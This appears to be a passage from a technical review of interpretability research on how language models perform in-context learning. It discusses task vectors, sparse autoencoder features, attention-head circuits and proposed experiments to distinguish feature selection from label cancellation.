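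A stricter test would use different queries in the two prompts. If the clean prompt asks about Japan and the corrupted one about France, copying the task should produce "Paris" and copying the answer should produce "Tokyo". The other task, in which the model had to infer from examples whether to translate English words into French or Spanish, has the same ambiguity. Swapping a 92-dimensional subspace changed the output language in about two-thirds of cases, but both prompts again asked about the same word.

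Tang and colleagues call their concept subspace dominant, but they don't claim that one subspace explains all prompting or that the whole circuit is low-dimensional. Their data support this limited claim. They added the effects of demonstrations to prompts that had none, using either the concept subspace or the supposedly irrelevant directions. With information from one demonstration, accuracy was 51% for the concept subspace and 39% for the other directions. With information from twelve, it was about 66% and 58%.

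### A country that the prompt never mentions

Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, avoid the problem of copied answers by patching between prompts that require different kinds of answer. One prompt pairs cities with the capitals of their countries and ends with "Florence", so the answer is "Rome". Another pairs cities with their countries' telephone codes and ends with "Oshawa", so the answer is Canada's code. If the model first identifies the country, copying that intermediate result from the second prompt into the first should make it output "Ottawa", which is not the answer to either prompt.

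One pair of attention heads in layer 24 of Gemma-2-27B had this effect. In one set of tests, the researchers patched from prompts that paired universities with calling codes into prompts that paired cities with capitals, using twenty demonstrations per prompt. The capital of the first prompt's country became the model's top answer in more than 40% of cases and reached the top ten in at least 73%. Without the patch, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. This is strong evidence that the model identifies the country and later uses it to find the capital. The effect was weak with two demonstrations, and the 2-billion-parameter version of the model had only a noisy form of the mechanism.

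In the feature-identification account, the country is a hidden feature of the query, while the choice between capital and telephone code is part of the latent concept. Hong and colleagues found other heads, mostly in later layers, whose outputs reflect this choice. These outputs changed little when they shuffled the answers among the demonstrations. The set of answers was enough to determine which kind of answer the heads represented, as task recognition predicts. The experiment therefore shows how the model computes and applies a feature, but not how it uses the pairing of inputs with answers to select one.

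### Task vectors

A task vector is an activation that makes a model perform a task without demonstrations. Researchers give the model many prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" and average the middle-layer residual stream at the arrows. They then add this average to the residual stream while the model processes a prompt that contains only "fast →". If the model answers "slow", the vector has conveyed the task of finding opposites. Groups led by Hendel and Todd independently discovered such vectors in 2023. A "function vector" is usually a similar vector built from the outputs of selected attention heads.

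Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, decomposed task vectors with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, many of which have a recognizable meaning, using only a few at a time. Passing a task vector through the autoencoder produced many irrelevant features. The researchers therefore adjusted the feature weights so that the rebuilt vector still induced the task but used as few features as possible, which removed 50–80% of the active features.

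The features that remained included two kinds, which they studied in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 1:

- Task-execution features are most active just before an answer, with 90% of their activation on the arrows. In ordinary text, one of them responds to "and" in "hot and cold". Adding a single such feature to a prompt without demonstrations usually helps with one task or a few closely related ones.
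- Task-detection features respond to completed examples, with 97% of their activation on the answers in the demonstrations.

Removing a task's detection features substantially weakened its execution features, even when the researchers held the attention patterns fixed. This link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. About 500 of the circuit's nodes, each representing one feature at one type of token, recovered 60% of the model's performance on average. The researchers searched only the last eight of the eighteen layers, so they could not determine where the features of the inputs come from.

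The model could use detection features to check whether an input and an answer fit a task, but some of these features may respond only to the type of answer. For example, a feature that the researchers describe as a country detector is active on names such as "Bulgaria" and "Ireland" in news text, where no task is being demonstrated. Shuffling the answers in a prompt, as Hong and colleagues did, would test this. If the feature were equally active when countries are paired with the wrong cities, that would be evidence that it responds to the answer type and not to whether the answer matches the input.

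In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to infer a number $k$ from five examples of $x \to x+k$. The query gives no information about $k$, and an answer such as 47 fits many values of $k$ unless the model also considers the input. In Llama-3-8B-instruct, three of the 1,024 attention heads carried most of the information about $k$. Adding their average outputs to a prompt without examples gave 79% accuracy, compared with 87% for ordinary five-example prompts. Replacing these heads' outputs in ordinary prompts with averages over all values of $k$ reduced accuracy to 43%. Doing the same to three heads chosen at random from the other important ones barely changed accuracy.

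Each head represents $k$ in six dimensions. Four follow repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which identify the last digit of $k$. The other two represent its size. Hong and colleagues found a simpler arrangement in a two-layer transformer trained only on this kind of task. Its task vectors lay almost exactly on a line, in order of $k$, and a vector between two known ones made the network add an intermediate number. In networks trained to continue points around a circle, the task vectors formed a smooth curve ordered by the circle's radius. These networks show that numerical concepts can have a simple geometry, but Llama's more complicated representation suggests that the geometry depends on what else the model has learned.

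*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traces off-by-one addition in several language models to three groups of attention heads: previous token, function induction and consolidation heads. The answers in this task differ from the usual sums, so a model can't get them right by recalling those sums.

### How demonstrations add up

If a model keeps a tally, each demonstration should contribute separately to the task vector. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They let the final token attend to only one demonstration and the query, and recorded the resulting function vector. A weighted sum of these vectors explained, on average, at least 87.5% of the variation in the full prompt's vector. Adding the sum to a prompt without demonstrations also produced most of the full vector's effect on accuracy.

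In some prompts, two-thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous because they fitted both the intended rule and another rule, such as copying the input. The relevant heads attended more to the unambiguous demonstrations, even when the researchers blocked information from passing between demonstrations. This difference was larger when information could pass between them.

This would be a sensible way to learn, but the heads might be using a simpler cue. If the answer in an ambiguous demonstration is identical to the input, a head that gives more weight to pairs whose input and answer differ would show the same preference without assessing any rules. Testing ambiguous examples that fit two rules other than copying would distinguish between these explanations.

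Hu and colleagues also found that when the signal from one example contained an error, the signals from later examples often pointed in the direction that would correct it. Adding independent signals can average out errors, but it can't explain why later signals would depend on earlier errors. This finding is compatible with the additive approximation because the approximation leaves some variation unexplained.

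Task vectors also have limits. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, report that fixed vectors fail on tasks that require more complex work on the input. They replace the vector with an operation on each head's output,

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $u'$ is what the head would produce without the demonstrations, $b$ is what it retrieves from them, and $w$ is the share of its attention that stays on other tokens. If 30% of the attention goes to the demonstrations, $w$ is 0.7. This formula is exact for every softmax attention head, so it doesn't favor any account of in-context learning. The empirical finding is that values of $w$ and $b$ averaged over many queries still work on new ones, and that the important positions and layers are few and differ between tasks.

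Adding sentiment labeled with "foo" and "bar" to their eight tasks would be informative. If heads retrieve "foo" for happy queries and "bar" for unhappy ones, averaging $b$ should mix the two labels, and the method should do badly. If the method did well, the model would have to store the whole mapping in a form that does not depend on the query.

### Retrieving labels from similar demonstrations

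Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, describe a circuit of this retrieving kind. They studied sentence classification in Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly with four demonstrations. The circuit has three steps:

1. The model summarizes each input at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:".
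2. Attention heads copy this summary to the label token, which then represents both the text and the label.
3. At the final colon, other heads look for label tokens whose stored text resembles the query and copy their labels.

Probes confirmed that the colons contain enough information to classify the texts. The copying in the second step occurred whether or not the label was correct. In the third step, more than half of the heads that attended strongly to labels did not attend more to the correct one. The heads that did so compared texts in a small subspace. These heads differed partly between datasets.

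The researchers then cut each connection throughout Llama 3 8B. The model's accuracy was 68.6% with intact demonstrations.

| Connection removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| From each demonstration's text to its colon | −30.6 |
| From the query's text to the final colon | −28.4 |
| From each demonstration's colon to its label | −3.4 |
| From the labels to the final colon | −10.2 |
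| All demonstrations left out, for comparison | −17.9 |

Removing the same number of random connections lowered performance by less than two points. The results support a weaker claim than Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the circuit is dominant. The two largest losses come from cutting the colons off from the text they summarize, which would lower performance under any explanation. Removing the connections specific to the circuit has a smaller effect. Even when the final colon couldn't attend to any label, the model did almost eight points better than without demonstrations. The researchers acknowledge such bypasses, for example that the final colon can read earlier colons, where the model has already made its own predictions.

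As the six reviews showed, voting by similarity and weighting features can be the same calculation. The small subspace makes the two even more alike. If a head compares only sentiment, the "similar" demonstrations are those with the same sentiment as the query, so the head applies a single hidden feature. Researchers still disagree about how the model comes to rely on that head rather than on one that compares topics.

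The model may not need to choose between sentiment and topic. Suppose one head always averages the labels of reviews with the same sentiment as the query, and another always averages the labels of reviews with the same topic. The next table applies both heads to the six reviews, with the positive dessert review as the query, "foo" as +1 and "bar" as −1. The right-hand column relabels the reviews by topic, so that film reviews get "foo".

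| Head | Labels follow sentiment | Labels follow topic |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (reads reviews 1, 2 and 3) | foo, foo, foo: +1 | foo, bar, foo: +1/3 |
| Topic (reads reviews 2, 5 and 6) | foo, bar, bar: −1/3 | bar, bar, bar: −1 |
| Sum | +2/3, so "foo" | −2/3, so "bar" |

Both answers are correct, although the feature each head matches on did not change. The relevant head retrieves labels that agree with each other, while the labels from the irrelevant head partly cancel out. This is the soft form of the feature-identification account, in which no component has to score the features first.

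Researchers could use the same relabeling to tell cancellation from active selection. They would keep the reviews and the query fixed, switch the labels from sentiment to topic, and measure the two heads. If only cancellation occurs, the sentiment head should attend to the same reviews as before, and each unit of what it retrieves should affect the output as much as before. If selection occurs, the head's attention should spread out or later layers should give its output less weight. If there is a selection signal, copying it from a topic prompt into a sentiment prompt should make the model answer by topic, even if the two prompts use different label words. Cho and colleagues' comparison of datasets can't distinguish cancellation from selection because the texts changed along with the labels.

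### Has anyone observed the comparison itself?

These experiments give good evidence that language models represent inferred tasks and use them. The evidence is much weaker for the preceding step, in which the labels determine which feature matters.

If a model explicitly compares features, the comparison should be detectable in its activations. In the tally, a review adds $y_i\,h_j(x_i)$ to the score of feature $j$. For sentiment, this product changes sign if a researcher reverses either the review's sentiment or its label, and stays the same if both are reversed. An activation would be direct evidence of scoring if it followed this pattern for arbitrary labels, added up across demonstrations and changed which feature decides the answer.

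None of the experiments described here combines all of these tests. The label tokens that Cho and colleagues examined contain information about both the text and the label, so a model could compare the two there, but this doesn't show that it does. Hu and colleagues come closest, because inferring $k$ requires the model to combine each input with its answer, and they traced most of the information about $k$ to the answer tokens. However, their models infer the value of $k$ in a known operation and don't choose among unrelated features of a text.

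Other recent work has similar limits. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) prompted Llama-3.1 70B with 24 demonstrations, each pairing a description with a label. It located the attention heads that matter when the descriptions, the labels or the query are corrupted, and measured how strongly heads contribute to a conceptual subspace. Corrupting each part separately shows which heads depend on it, but not which heads compare two parts, because a comparison depends on how the parts match. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* reports that models can create subspaces in which evidence accumulates. This resembles a running score, but the evidence could concern a familiar task as easily as a newly paired feature and label.

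If researchers found no component that scores how well features agree with labels, that would count against explicit selection but not against the softer form of the account. In the softer form, fixed heads retrieve labels, and the outputs of heads that retrieve inconsistent labels cancel out, so the agreement between features and labels appears only in the sum of the heads' outputs.
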